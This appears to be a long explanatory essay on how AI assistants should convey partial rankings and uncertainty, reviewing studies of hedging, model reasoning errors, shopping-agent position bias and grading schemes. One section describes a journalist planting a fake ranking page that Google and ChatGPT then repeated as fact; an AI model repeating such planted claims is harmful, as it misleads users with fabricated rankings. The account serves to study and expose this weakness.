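The phrase also loses some detail. For a single comparison, GRADE has four levels of wording: a treatment "reduces" the risk, "probably reduces" it, "may reduce" it, or has "very uncertain" effects. The guidance for networks combines these into two. Zinc with probiotics has low-certainty evidence and *L. rhamnosus* GG with smectite has very-low-certainty evidence, but both "may be" among the most effective. The wording for the two leading zinc combinations omits the "probably" that normally marks moderate certainty. The sample answer therefore adds "very uncertain"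 for *L. rhamnosus* GG with smectite, and a cautious assistant could write "is probably among" for the two leading zinc combinations.

### Numbered lists, stars and tables

People expect the best option at the top of a list, and designers encourage that expectation. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025), a collection of design guidance, advises "List the most likely option first". A reader who sees "1. A, 2. B, 3. C" may take it as a ranking, even if the assistant adds that the order means nothing. Bullets under a heading such as "No product beat these" avoid the numbers, although one option still has to come first.

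Position doesn't always change what people choose. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes a shopping experiment in which one in five products was sponsored, so random choice would pick a sponsored product about 20% of the time. When a chatbot only placed the sponsored products first, people chose a sponsored product 26.8% of the time, which was not significantly more often than with an ordinary search page. The 95% interval around the 26.8% ran from 22.5% to 31.2%, so the comparison is closer to unresolved than to a tie.

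Order has a clearer effect when the reader is another AI system. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), AI shopping agents chose the first-listed product in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% when the products' descriptions gave them little reason to prefer either one. This bias is a good reason to randomise the order of a shortlist that a program will read.

Star ratings can hide real differences between products and also show differences that the evidence doesn't support. Suppose a website converts scores out of 100 into five stars, rounded to the nearest half star. Products A, B and C get 4 stars and D gets 3.5, which happens to match the laboratory results. But products scoring 75.1 and 84.9 would also both get 4 stars, even though the gap between them is more than twice the 4.2-point margin of error. Products scoring 74.9 and 75.1 would get 3.5 and 4 stars, even though the 0.2-point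 gap is well within that margin.

A table can show a partial ranking properly if it has a column for it:

| Product | Score | Beats | Beaten by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | D | none |
| B | 80 | D | none |
| C | 77 | D | none |
| D | 70 | none | A, B and C |

The last column shows which options are unbeaten. Readers may still be tempted to rank A above B by score, so the table needs a note that gaps of less than about 5.5 points may be due to chance. Alphabetical order happens to match the scores here, so the order of the rows also looks like a ranking. Sorting the rows by price, and saying so in the table's label, would fix this and help the shopper choose.

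### Does admitting uncertainty put people off?

Advisers who admit to not knowing which option is best might fear that people will stop listening. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, tested this in 11 studies with 4,806 participants, who forecast uncertain events after receiving advice. They varied the adviser's confidence separately from the certainty of the advice. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) gives some of the wordings. Unconfident advisers began with "I am not sure, but I think". Advisers giving uncertain advice said a team had a "57 percent chance" of winning, called it "more likely" to win, or gave a range of points.

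People thought less of advisers who said they weren't sure, but they rated uncertain advice at least as highly as certain advice. When they had to choose between two advisers, most preferred the one who gave uncertain advice. For an assistant, this favours "The test doesn't separate A from B" over "I'm not sure, but I think A". Both admit uncertainty, but the first does so with a confident statement about the evidence.

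The one exception was the word "probably", which people disliked when a confident adviser used it. GRADE uses "probably" for moderate-certainty evidence, so the finding is a reason to test GRADE's wording on patients before relying on it in an assistant. Patients reading about a drug may react differently from sports fans making a forecast.

*Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) tested whether people follow advice, which is different from liking it. In 12 studies, 17,615 participants made predictions, mostly about sports, and then saw the best guess of a statistical model or a human adviser. Some also saw a range, such as a 75% chance that two teams would score between 30 and 60 points in total. Most studies then asked people whether to submit their own prediction or the one they were shown for a cash bonus. In all but one study, people were more likely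 to follow the advice when it came with a range, though the difference wasn't always statistically significant.

The effect didn't depend on the quality of the advice, so a range can make bad advice more persuasive too. An assistant should give a range only when data support it.

Expressing uncertainty in numbers also seems to lower trust less than expressing it in words. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about UK unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a single figure, while others also saw a range or a sentence saying that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. On a seven-point scale, trust in the figure averaged 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and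 3.51 with the sentence. Only the drop for the sentence was statistically significant. Across the four online experiments, a range lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 standard deviations, and an explicit statement in words lowered it by 0.55. Neither changed trust in the source much.

The fifth experiment took place on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about a live article on unemployment. Those who saw "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" thought the figure was less certain than those who saw 3.9% alone, but they trusted it just as much.

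Elsewhere in the same project, adding only the word "estimated" didn't make people see a figure as more uncertain. In another experiment, halving or doubling the range made no significant difference to how uncertain the figure seemed. People noticed the range but took little from its width. An assistant that says "A's lead over B is two points, but it could be anything from minus two to plus six" should therefore add the conclusion, "so either could be better".

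### How people respond to hedges from AI

Hedges help most when an AI system uses them only where it is likely to be wrong. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, showed 210 people recordings of a puzzle task in which a person tells an AI system which piece to place but can't see the board. With the system's ordinary messages, people accepted 78% of wrong placements and couldn't tell right ones from wrong ones. When the messages described the chosen piece precisely and hedged on the wrong placements, people accepted 36% of the wrong ones and 74% of the right ones.

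The researchers knew which placements were wrong and hedged those. When they instead used the model's own estimate of its uncertainty to decide where to hedge, the hedges did more harm than good. An assistant that ranks products is in a better position, because it can calculate from the test which pairs are unresolved and hedge only those. For example, it could say "D is worse than the rest, but the test can't separate A, B and C." A general warning such as "These results may not be reliable" would make readers doubt D's last place as much as A's lead.

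The evidence on general hedges is mixed. In 2024, Kim and colleagues found that phrases such as "I'm not sure" made people less willing to accept a language model's answers. Poelitz and colleagues summarise that study as showing no gain in accuracy. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, summarise work on the same phrases as showing that they reduce reliance on wrong answers, and that the impersonal "there is an uncertainty" has a weaker effect. If the second summary is right, the first-person wording that makes human advisers less popular may be useful when an assistant's whole answer is shaky and the user should check it.

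More detail about uncertainty doesn't reliably make people more careful. Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, with AI answers that were right half the time. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on individual words. Shading made people agree with the AI more often. Scores for each step made them less confident in their own answers, but also less likely to check other sources. No format reliably improved accuracy.

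Of these, scores for each step are the most like a confidence figure for each pair of products. If an assistant listed six such figures, its answer might seem so thoroughly checked that no reader would check it further.

Explaining the uncertainty may add little as well. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found in an experiment that explaining an AI system's uncertainty changed neither people's confidence in their decisions nor how much they said they relied on the system. But people were 0.2 to 0.4 points more confident, on a seven-point scale, when the system's stated certainty was high. If an assistant has room for only one sentence, it should state which comparison is open rather than explain why.

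Readers can also interpret the same hedge differently in different languages. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, showed bilingual people the opening words of AI answers to hard geography questions, such as "I think it's", and had them choose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on strongly worded answers 66% of the time in English and 79% in Japanese. They were also more likely to rely on hedged answers in Japanese, where such phrases are a normal part of polite speech. An assistant that translates "I think A is better" word for word may therefore sound surer than intended. "No test has compared A with B" should keep its meaning better in translation, although the study didn't test such sentences.

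Even when an answer clearly says that the evidence doesn't rank some of the options, readers may fill in a ranking themselves. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that merely having the option to ask an AI tool almost ended people's willingness to leave a question unanswered, even in a study of 310 people where all the AI advice was wrong. People who turn to an assistant seem to want something they can use as an answer, which is another reason to suggest a default choice while saying which options the evidence doesn't rank.

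### Patient decision aids

Medicine has long used patient decision aids, which inform people without naming a best option. They set out the options, give the evidence on benefits and harms, and help people work out what matters to them. The Cochrane review *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024) combines 209 trials covering 107,698 participants and 71 decisions.

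Compared with usual care, people who used a decision aid scored 11.9 points higher out of 100 on knowledge of their options and were almost twice as likely to judge the risks accurately. They were probably about 75% more likely to make an informed choice that matched their values. They also felt less conflicted about what they valued and were 28% less likely to leave the decision to the clinician. Using an aid during a consultation made it about 1.5 minutes longer.

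These results count against the idea that people can't decide unless they are given a single pick. The aids also didn't make people regret their choice more. Regret was 1.2 points lower with an aid, with an interval from 3.1 points lower to 0.6 higher. The reviewers describe this as no difference, which is fair given how narrow the interval is.

But besides not naming a best option, a decision aid may take patients through exercises on their own values, which a paragraph from an assistant doesn't do. Usual care in these trials ranged from general information to nothing at all, so the benefits could come mostly from the extra information. An aid that ended with "most people like you should choose P" might have done as well, or better.

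### The missing comparison

Few studies, if any, have compared a partial ranking with a single pick. The experiments on uncertain advice mostly concern a single forecast or figure, and the AI studies mostly concern answers that are either right or wrong.

*Straight to the Product* (2026) has more direct evidence, from what real shoppers did after an AI answer. Visits to the page of a product the assistant had named rose from 0.02 to 2.07 per 100 answers. The researchers detected no difference between answers that named one product and answers that named several, so a shortlist may not stop people from acting. But a list of several products isn't necessarily a partial ranking, and a visit doesn't show whether the product suited the shopper.

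*AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) compared an assistant that recommends an option with one that builds on the user's own reasoning. More participants found the one that built on their reasoning helpful (81% against 71%), but more said they would use the recommending assistant in real life (86% against 76%), and it took slightly less mental effort. People may value help with thinking and still choose a quick recommendation, so asking them which answer they like won't show which one serves them better.

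Records of real conversations can't fill the gap alone. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that such records show what users say next but mostly miss what users believe and later decide.

A direct experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give shoppers one of the three answers about products A to D, vary the prices, and let them buy. They would record how many people buy D, how many switch to B when it is much cheaper, and how many believe afterwards that the test showed A to be better than B. If 60% of those who read "A is the best" held that belief, about 390 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 50% among those who read the partial ranking.

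## How current models answer these questions, and where they go wrong

If a model misreads which pairs of options the evidence ranks, good wording won't fix its answer. Hosseini and colleagues tested how well models read such evidence by giving them lists of preferences and asking questions, only some of which the lists settled. Other researchers have studied how models choose between near-identical products, and how much their recommendations change from one request to the next. Newer models have replaced most of those tested, so the results are better evidence of the kinds of mistakes models make than of how often current models make them.

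### Questions that a list does or doesn't settle

Hosseini and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's downloadable model, GPT-OSS 120B. All four now have successors. For each type of question, the researchers wrote two versions about the same lists, one that the list settled and one that it didn't. Each model answered each type 30 times. On the unsettled questions, an answer counted as correct only if it said the list didn't settle the matter.

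Thirty runs give only a rough error rate. If a model is right in half of them, the 95% interval is about 33% to 67%. But the largest gaps in this study are much wider than this interval.

The lists contain no noisy scores or badly run trials, so it is clear what the evidence ranks, and any mistake is a mistake in reading the ranking. An assistant working from real product tests could make the same mistakes and others.

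### Choosing by the top item

Suppose someone likes pizza best, then sushi, then burgers, then tacos. They would rather have pizza and burgers than sushi and tacos, because they prefer pizza to sushi and burgers to tacos. But the ranking doesn't settle whether they would rather have pizza and tacos or sushi and burgers, because it doesn't show how much more they like one dish than the next. These two meals are a trade-off pair, since the first includes their favourite and the second avoids their least favourite.

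On such questions, all four models chose the bundle with the higher-ranked top item, here pizza and tacos, in 80% to 100% of runs. This held whether the list was complete, cut short or contained ties. When the list was cut short or contained ties, the prompt explicitly allowed the answer "Can't decide", but no model gave it more than 20% of the time. The models were almost always right on the matched questions that did have an answer.

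The rule works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. When one bundle had a single well-liked item and the other had about 20 items, each a little less preferred, all four models still chose the single item every time.

Choosing by the top item would be reasonable if the model stated that assumption, as in "Pizza and tacos, if getting your favourite matters most." But the models applied the rule without stating it in 70% to 100% of runs. Even with credit for answers that stated the assumption, the best score was only 23%.

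An assistant that treated a patient's priorities this way would read "preventing attacks matters most" as "only preventing attacks matters". It would recommend drug P to everyone who said the first, although drug Q is better for patients who give benefit a weight between 1/2 and 2/3.

The error persisted when the researchers replaced the study's artificial lists with plain-English questions about real dishes and only one person's preferences. GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS 120B recognised at most 2% of the unsettled bundle questions as unsettled. When a question involved a dish the person had never ranked, they recognised the gap 33% to 53% of the time. A missing item is easier to notice than a trade-off, where every item is on the list and the model has to work out that no answer follows.

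### Giving places to unranked items

Models also ranked items that the list left out. In one task, the prompt named four items, only two of which were on the list, and asked for an ordering of the ranked items only. Most answers ranked all four. GPT-5.2, Claude and GPT-OSS never gave the correct partial ranking, and Gemini gave it at most 20% of the time.

It may be reasonable to guess that the two missing items rank below the others, but that doesn't show which of the two ranks higher. Models sometimes ranked them in the order of their labels. The equivalent mistake with products would be to take a magazine's list of the ten best vacuum cleaners and add two it never mentioned as eleventh and twelfth.

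Another task was to count how many people preferred one item to another when some lists contained only one of the two. With 50-item lists, Gemini gave the right answer 10% of the time. In 89% of its wrong answers, it had counted everyone who listed only the first item as preferring it. I think this is more defensible than the study's scoring suggests, because the researchers made the lists by removing the lowest-ranked items, so a missing item did rank lower. The shortcut fails when an item is missing because the person never tried it, as when a reviewer has tested only one of two kettles.

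Ties at a cut-off caused a similar problem. If several items tie for the places around fifth, the list doesn't show whether a particular one of them is in the top five. When asked directly about a tied item, GPT-5.2 answered "uncertain" 63% of the time, Claude 40%, GPT-OSS 30% and Gemini never. When the prompt asked for the top items first and then for a yes or no about one of the tied items, all four answered yes at least 90% of the time. Asking whether an item is one of the five best may therefore lead models to answer yes.

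### Committing without a chain, and missing one that exists

The models made opposite errors when the evidence came as separate comparisons. The prompt listed up to 150 pairwise preferences among 100 items. To tell whether one item ranks above another, a model has to look for a chain of preferences from the first to the second, such as *a* over *b* and *b* over *c*. If there is no chain in either direction, the pair is unranked.

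The table gives the percentage of correct answers with 150 statements and, where a chain existed, a chain length of nine. "With option" means the prompt offered a choice of answers, including one for not having enough information.

| Model | Chain exists | Chain exists, with option | No chain | No chain, with option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 33 | 0 | 100 |
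| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 10 | 97 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 23 | 10 | 100 | 100 |

Without the option, Claude always named a winner, so it gave an unsupported order for every unranked pair. GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS usually stopped searching too soon and failed to give an order that the statements implied. They found every chain of three, but only about three quarters of the chains of five.

The high scores of GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS on unranked pairs are therefore less impressive than they look. If half the questions had an answer, GPT-5.2 would score 57% overall and GPT-OSS 62%, while a model that always replied "I can't tell" would score 50%.

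In 87% of its wrong answers, Claude picked a winner by comparing how many other items each one beat or lost to. In the rest, it identified that no chain existed but picked a winner anyway. Gemini's wrong answers included both of these errors, and in others it treated the question as if it contained a typing error. In the earlier example, counting wins would rank vacuum cleaner A above B because A beats two machines and B beats one, although no evidence compares A with B.

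The models split the same way when each statement named the best item in a small group, as a magazine does in a group test. Claude and Gemini often ranked pairs of items whose order the group results didn't determine, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS never did.

### What prompts and code can fix

Adding the "not enough information" option made all four models recognise every unranked pair in the chain task. Gemini found no fewer chains with the option, but Claude went from finding every nine-step chain to finding a third of them. On the same half-and-half mix of questions, the option would raise Gemini's score from 75% to 100% and Claude's from 50% to about 67%, but lower the scores of GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS to 55%.

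The option helped much less on the bundle questions. Three of the four models did not use it and kept choosing by the top item. A general warning that the preferences might not settle the question helped more, but it also made models less likely to answer correctly when the preferences did settle it. With the warning, GPT-5.2 identified 80% of the unsettled bundle questions, up from none, but its score on the settled ones fell from 100% to 43%. Gemini's results changed similarly.

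Worked examples helped most when they matched the question. After seeing examples about items that a person had never ranked, Claude, Gemini and GPT-OSS recognised 83% to 97% of questions of that kind. After seeing examples about bundles, all three recognised none of those questions. The models seem to have copied the pattern without learning when to withhold an answer, and users rarely know in advance which kind of example to show them.

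Letting the models write and run programs removed the mistakes caused by long lists, but only on questions that had an answer. On bundle and ranking questions that the evidence didn't settle, every answer was wrong because the models wrote their assumption into the program. Seeing the program run without errors might make someone trust the answer more.

These results suggest that newer models are more likely to have stopped missing long chains than to have stopped choosing by the top item. Missing a long chain is a failure of search, which better reasoning or a short program should fix. A model that chooses by the top item is treating a question with no answer as if it had one, and more computing power doesn't obviously help with that.

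Models also had trouble noticing that no answer was right when they had to choose from a menu of ways to divide items among people, even though the menu included "none of the above". When no listed allocation met the required standard, GPT-5.2, Gemini and GPT-OSS chose "none" about 60% of the time and Claude only 3%. No model chose "none" when a listed allocation met the standard.

### Does one ranking fit a model's choices?

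A developer could avoid these problems by asking a model to compare every pair of options and building a ranking from the results, but only if the model's choices fit a ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested whether they do in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, using seven models whose weights are public. They used four sets of 50 items: US cities to compare by population, isotopes by half-life, jokes by funniness, and people whom a runaway car might hit. Each model had to choose one item from every pair many times, with four wordings of the question and the items in both orders.

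Some choices formed cycles, so no ranking could match them. GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, and the executive before an old woman, but it strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman before the athlete.

Chance can produce a few such cycles, so the researchers checked whether one ranking plus random noise could explain them. If choices come from one ranking with independent noise, and A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then

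Pr(A beats C) ≥ the larger of Pr(A beats B) and Pr(B beats C)

If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, for example, A should beat C at least 70% of the time. Nearly every combination of model and task broke this rule more than noise could explain. The result held when the researchers looked at one wording and one order of presentation at a time.

They then tried a mixture of rankings, a model in which each answer follows one ranking drawn at random from several. Three sensible rankings can together produce a cycle. If a third of answers follow A > B > C, a third B > C > A and a third C > A > B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time.

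The mixture extends the Bradley–Terry formula from one ranking to several:

Pr(X beats Y) = Σ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) × *x*ₖ / (*x*ₖ + *y*ₖ)]

The sum runs over the rankings. Here πₖ is the share of answers that follow ranking *k*, *x*ₖ and *y*ₖ are the strengths of X and Y in that ranking, and αₖ is the chance that the model chooses by coin toss.

Chawla and colleagues measured the effective number of rankings, which is one when a single ranking has all the weight and rises as the weight spreads out. For city populations, the number was one for two of Google's Gemma models and nearly five for OLMo 3 7B. For the car dilemmas, it ranged from one for Gemma 4 31B to almost five for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

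A model can give several different rankings because it is confused about facts, as well as because values compete. Denver is the 19th largest US city, but DeepSeek-R1 14B placed it 41st in its main ranking and third in two others, which together accounted for 41% of answers. A user who asked about Denver once would get a plain answer, with no hint that the next user might get the opposite one.

The mixture also predicted comparisons that the researchers had held back, usually at least as well as a single ranking did. The gains were largest for half-lives and the car dilemmas. They were small or absent for jokes and populations, even though some models appeared to have several rankings there, so the number of rankings isn't a reliable count of separate opinions. Noise that affects several comparisons at once could also explain some of the cycles. The study didn't let the models answer "I can't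 rank these", so it doesn't show how they would have responded with that option.

The usual advice for partial rankings is to name the unbeaten options. That is impossible in a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because every option loses to another. Averaging the choices into scores hides the cycle and still produces a winner.

On moral questions, the ranking a user gets can also depend heavily on the model. In the car dilemmas, the overall rankings from Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 31B were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.06. People's choices didn't fit one ranking either. About 59% followed a ranking that protected children and pregnant women, and 26% followed one that protected doctors and executives. A model that gives one firm answer hides that disagreement. Hosseini and colleagues also cite a kidney-allocation study in which models failed to reproduce people's indecision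 over hard moral choices.

### Where a product appears on the page

Shopping agents, which buy products for a user, often have to choose between nearly equal options. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop to test what sways these choices. Each page showed eight products in two rows of four. The researchers made 500 versions of the page for each of eight kinds of product, shuffling the positions and varying the prices, ratings, review counts and labels. They prompted the agents to make a good choice for a typical person.

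We can use their estimates to calculate how often each model would choose a product in each position if all eight products were identical. If position had no effect, the model would choose each one 12.5% of the time.

| Model | Most favoured place | Share | Least favoured place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | top row, second column | 27% | bottom row, first column | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | top row, first column | 37% | bottom row, third column | 4% |
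| Gemini 2.5 Flash | top row, third column | 20% | bottom row, second column | 6% |

For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the bottom row to the top raised its chance of being chosen about as much as halving its price. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and the effect persisted when they received a plain text list with no page layout. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top, so a shop that corrected for the old bias could have made the new one worse.

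The prompt also told each agent to explain what made its choice "superior", so an agent that chose a product partly because of its position would still have had to give reasons about the product itself. Those reasons could make a tie or an unresolved pair look like a ranking, as with an arbitrary pick between tied vacuum cleaners.

In simpler tests, one product was slightly cheaper or better rated than seven otherwise identical ones, so it dominated them. Agents still often chose one of the others. When the advantage was 0.1 of a star, Claude Sonnet 4 chose another product 29% of the time and the older GPT-4o 72% of the time, although Gemini 2.0 Flash never did. Agents made fewer mistakes when the gap in price or rating was larger. A 0.1-star difference may be too small to matter to a buyer, but choosing a lower-rated product had no benefit.

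Labels and descriptions also affected which products the agents chose. For a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time, an "Overall Pick" badge raised the share to 20% with GPT-4.1 and 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers had assigned the badge at random, so it was not evidence of quality, though a badge that a shop awards on merit might be. In another experiment, an AI system rewrote one seller's product description without inventing any features. The new description raised the product's share by 3 to 6 percentage points on average, and by 22 points for one mousepad.

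### The same default from different models

Models also settle on one answer when several are equally good. Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, gave six models logic puzzles with two to six correct solutions and told them that any correct solution would do. They posed each puzzle 32 times. Every model returned one solution far more often than it would have by picking at random.

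Different models often made the same arbitrary pick. On one set of puzzles, two models agreed on 63% to 91% of problems; they would have agreed on about 30% if one had picked at random. A user who checks one assistant's arbitrary pick against another's may therefore mistake a shared tendency for independent confirmation.

The models could still find the other solutions. When an added clue left only one solution, they usually gave it, even if they had rarely given it before. The solution they gave most often depended largely on the order in which the puzzle listed the possible values, and reversing that order often changed the answer.

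Shuffling the puzzle before each request spread the answers out more than asking the model to choose at random. This is another reason to break ties outside the model. But shuffling didn't help with calendar problems, where models favoured the earliest free time however the options were arranged.

### Brand lists that change with every request

Open-ended questions about brands produce much more variation. SparkToro, a market research company, had 600 volunteers put nearly 3,000 prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI (Neerman, 2026, *AI brand or product recommendations are extremely inconsistent*). When given the same prompt again, ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries each gave the same list of brands less than 1% of the time (Search Engine Journal, *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query*). They gave the same list in the same order less than 0.1% of the time. Claude was slightly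 more likely to repeat a list but less likely to repeat its order, according to MediaPost.

The lists may be less random than these figures make them seem. If each of ten brands had a 60% chance of reappearing, all ten would reappear only about 0.6% of the time. SparkToro found that a brand's frequency across many requests was more stable than its position in the list. Search Engine Land describes the positions as too unstable to mean anything.

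Variation is harmless, and can even be useful, when an assistant offers an unordered shortlist of brands that the evidence doesn't separate. It is a problem when the list is numbered. If one answer puts brand X above brand Y and the next puts Y above X, the same evidence can't support both, so at least one answer overclaims an order. (The evidence might differ if the assistant searched the web each time and found different pages.)

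How often a model names a brand shows what the model tends to say, not how good the product is. MediaPost reports that Rand Fishkin, SparkToro's co-founder, found research on how accurately AI tools answer factual questions but none on how accurately they identify the best brands.

Chatbots' product recommendations can be checked against laboratory tests. The Australian consumer group CHOICE, which runs its own laboratory, reports in *Can you trust AI to recommend products?* that chatbots recommended some poorly performing appliances and potentially dangerous items. The chatbots also tended to name brands instead of specific products. This subtly overstates the evidence, because a test of one washing machine is little evidence about the rest of the maker's range.

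### A ranking from one planted page

AI assistants can repeat a ranking that has no evidence behind it. In 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an article on his own website about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. It described a South Dakota contest that never took place and ranked Germain first, ahead of other reporters, some real and some invented. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he says Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact within 24 hours.

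Germain also made up a ranking of traffic police who were good with hula hoops. When the interviewer searched for it during the conversation, Google's AI summary named two of the invented officers and described their routines.

The trick was easy because almost nobody searches for hot-dog-eating journalists, as Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out, so Germain's page had no competition. When a Business Insider reporter published a rival ranking with herself at the top, the chatbot she was trying to fool still named Germain as champion. He thinks his ranking won because more pages mentioned it, including his own BBC article, which said the ranking was false. If he is right, the system was counting mentions without checking whether they supported the claim.

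One false page should have less influence on answers about a popular product, because many more pages discuss it, though those pages may not be independent. Germain cites a study in which about 44% of ChatGPT's answers to "best" questions drew on a blog post in which a company ranked itself first. He also found AI answers about a medical product that relied on a fake study the product's maker had put online. In such cases, an honest assistant would say that the only ranking comes from the seller. That leaves open which product is best and gives the user a reason to look elsewhere.

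### Signs of an overclaimed or withheld order

Asking a model "Are you sure?" is a poor way to check its answer, because the question can make it abandon a correct ranking. Asking "Isn't A one of the best?" may make it accept a wrong one. A safer check is to ask which result puts one option above another, then look at that result.

| Sign | Possible error | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A numbered list gives no results for neighbouring options | Overclaimed | Ask what shows that the first beats the second. |
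| The order changes in a new conversation | Overclaimed | Treat the options that keep swapping places as unranked until a source separates them. |
| The pick changes when you list the options in reverse | Overclaimed | Ignore the pick and compare the options' results. |
| The winner is best at one thing, and the answer mentions no drawbacks | Overclaimed | Ask what each rival does better. |
| An option has a place in the ranking, but no source tested it | Overclaimed | Take it out of the ranking. |
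| Every source leads back to the seller or to a single page | Overclaimed | Look for an independent test. |
| "It depends on your needs", with no needs named | Withheld | Ask which need would favour each option. |
| Every option gets similar praise despite clear differences in price or results | Withheld | Ask whether any option is worse on every measure. |
| "Nobody has compared them directly", and the answer stops there | Withheld | Ask whether comparisons with other options put one of them ahead. |
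| One general warning covers every comparison | Withheld | Ask which comparisons are firm and which are open. |

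## Grading a partial ranking

A user can check a single answer by asking why it ranks one option above another. A developer who wants to know whether a new model makes fewer ranking mistakes has to grade thousands of answers, and which model scores higher can depend on the grading scheme.

### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for any other reply. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares this with an exam in which a blank earns the same as a mistake. A student who is only 20% sure of an answer gains 0.2 points on average by writing it down and nothing by leaving a blank, so guessing always gives a higher expected score. The researchers checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. They argue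 that adding a few special tests for invented facts can't outweigh this incentive to guess, so developers need to change the main tests.

They propose telling the model the penalty for a mistake. Each question comes with an instruction to answer only if the model's confidence is above a threshold *t*, such as 0.75. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points.

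*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, shows how much the marking scheme matters. The researchers gave four models 4,326 factual questions and tested a simple way to reduce mistakes. Each model answered every question twice and withheld its answer if it judged the two attempts inconsistent. Under right-or-wrong marking, this lowered GPT-5's score from 0.49 to 0.42, because the model also withheld some correct answers. When the marking deducted a point for each mistake, the same method raised its score from 0.05 to 0.28. A developer using the first scheme would have dropped a method that improves the score under the second.

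Right-or-wrong marking also rewards guessing in rankings. A model that picks one of two products at random scores half a point on average, but it scores nothing if it answers that the test doesn't show which is better.

### Marking one pair at a time

A full ranking of four options makes six claims, one for each pair. Marking the whole ranking right or wrong would treat an answer with one mistake like an answer with six. A grader can instead apply the penalty rule to each pair:

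| What the answer says about the pair | Mark |
|---|---|
| The correct order | 1 |
| "Not separated" | 0 |
| The wrong order | −*t*/(1 − *t*) |

Suppose a model has a probability *p* of being right about the order. If it states that order, its average mark is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

Stating an order has a positive expected score only when *p*, the model's confidence in that order, is greater than *t*. When *p* is below *t*, "not separated" is the better reply. The penalty for a wrong order is 1 point at *t* = 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9.

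The usual 95% interval is much stricter, requiring a probability of about 97.5%, which corresponds to a penalty of 39 points. That may suit a choice between operations, but it seems excessive for a choice between kettles. In the laboratory test of four products, the model can assign a probability of 83% to A being better than B and 92% to B being better than C. It should state both orders at *t* = 0.75, only the second at *t* = 0.9, and neither at *t* = 0.975. A test therefore has to specify its threshold, because the threshold determines whether stating an order is justified or an overclaim.

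Suppose the true order of four kettles, from best to worst, is K, L, M, N. Answer 1 ranks them K, M, L, N, so it gets five pairs right and one wrong. In Answer 2, the assistant says that K and L both beat M and N, but that it can't rank K against L or M against N. Answer 2 therefore ranks four pairs, all correctly.

| Threshold *t* | Penalty | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
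| 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −4 | 4 |

With no penalty, the answer that ranks everything scores higher than the more cautious answer. They tie at *t* = 0.5, and the more cautious answer scores higher at any threshold above that.

These totals count every pair equally, which can be misleading when the user asked only which kettle is best. Answer 1 names the right kettle, and its mistake concerns the two in the middle. If it had swapped K and L instead, it would have recommended the wrong kettle and received the same total. A grader should also record whether the answer gives the right list of unbeaten options. By that measure, Answer 1 is right, while Answer 2 narrows the choice to two without finding the best.

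### Correctness, completeness and distance

A single total doesn't show whether a model lost marks by making mistakes or by holding back. Cheng and Hüllermeier (2011), in *Label Ranking with Abstention*, use two figures for systems that predict rankings and can decline to rank some pairs:

correctness = (right pairs − wrong pairs) / (right pairs + wrong pairs)

completeness = pairs ranked / all pairs

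Answer 1 has a correctness of 4/6, or 2/3, and a completeness of 1. Answer 2 has a correctness of 1 and a completeness of 2/3. An answer's correctness multiplied by its completeness equals its total mark at *t* = 0.5 divided by the number of pairs. This product is 2/3 for both answers, which is why they tied at that threshold.

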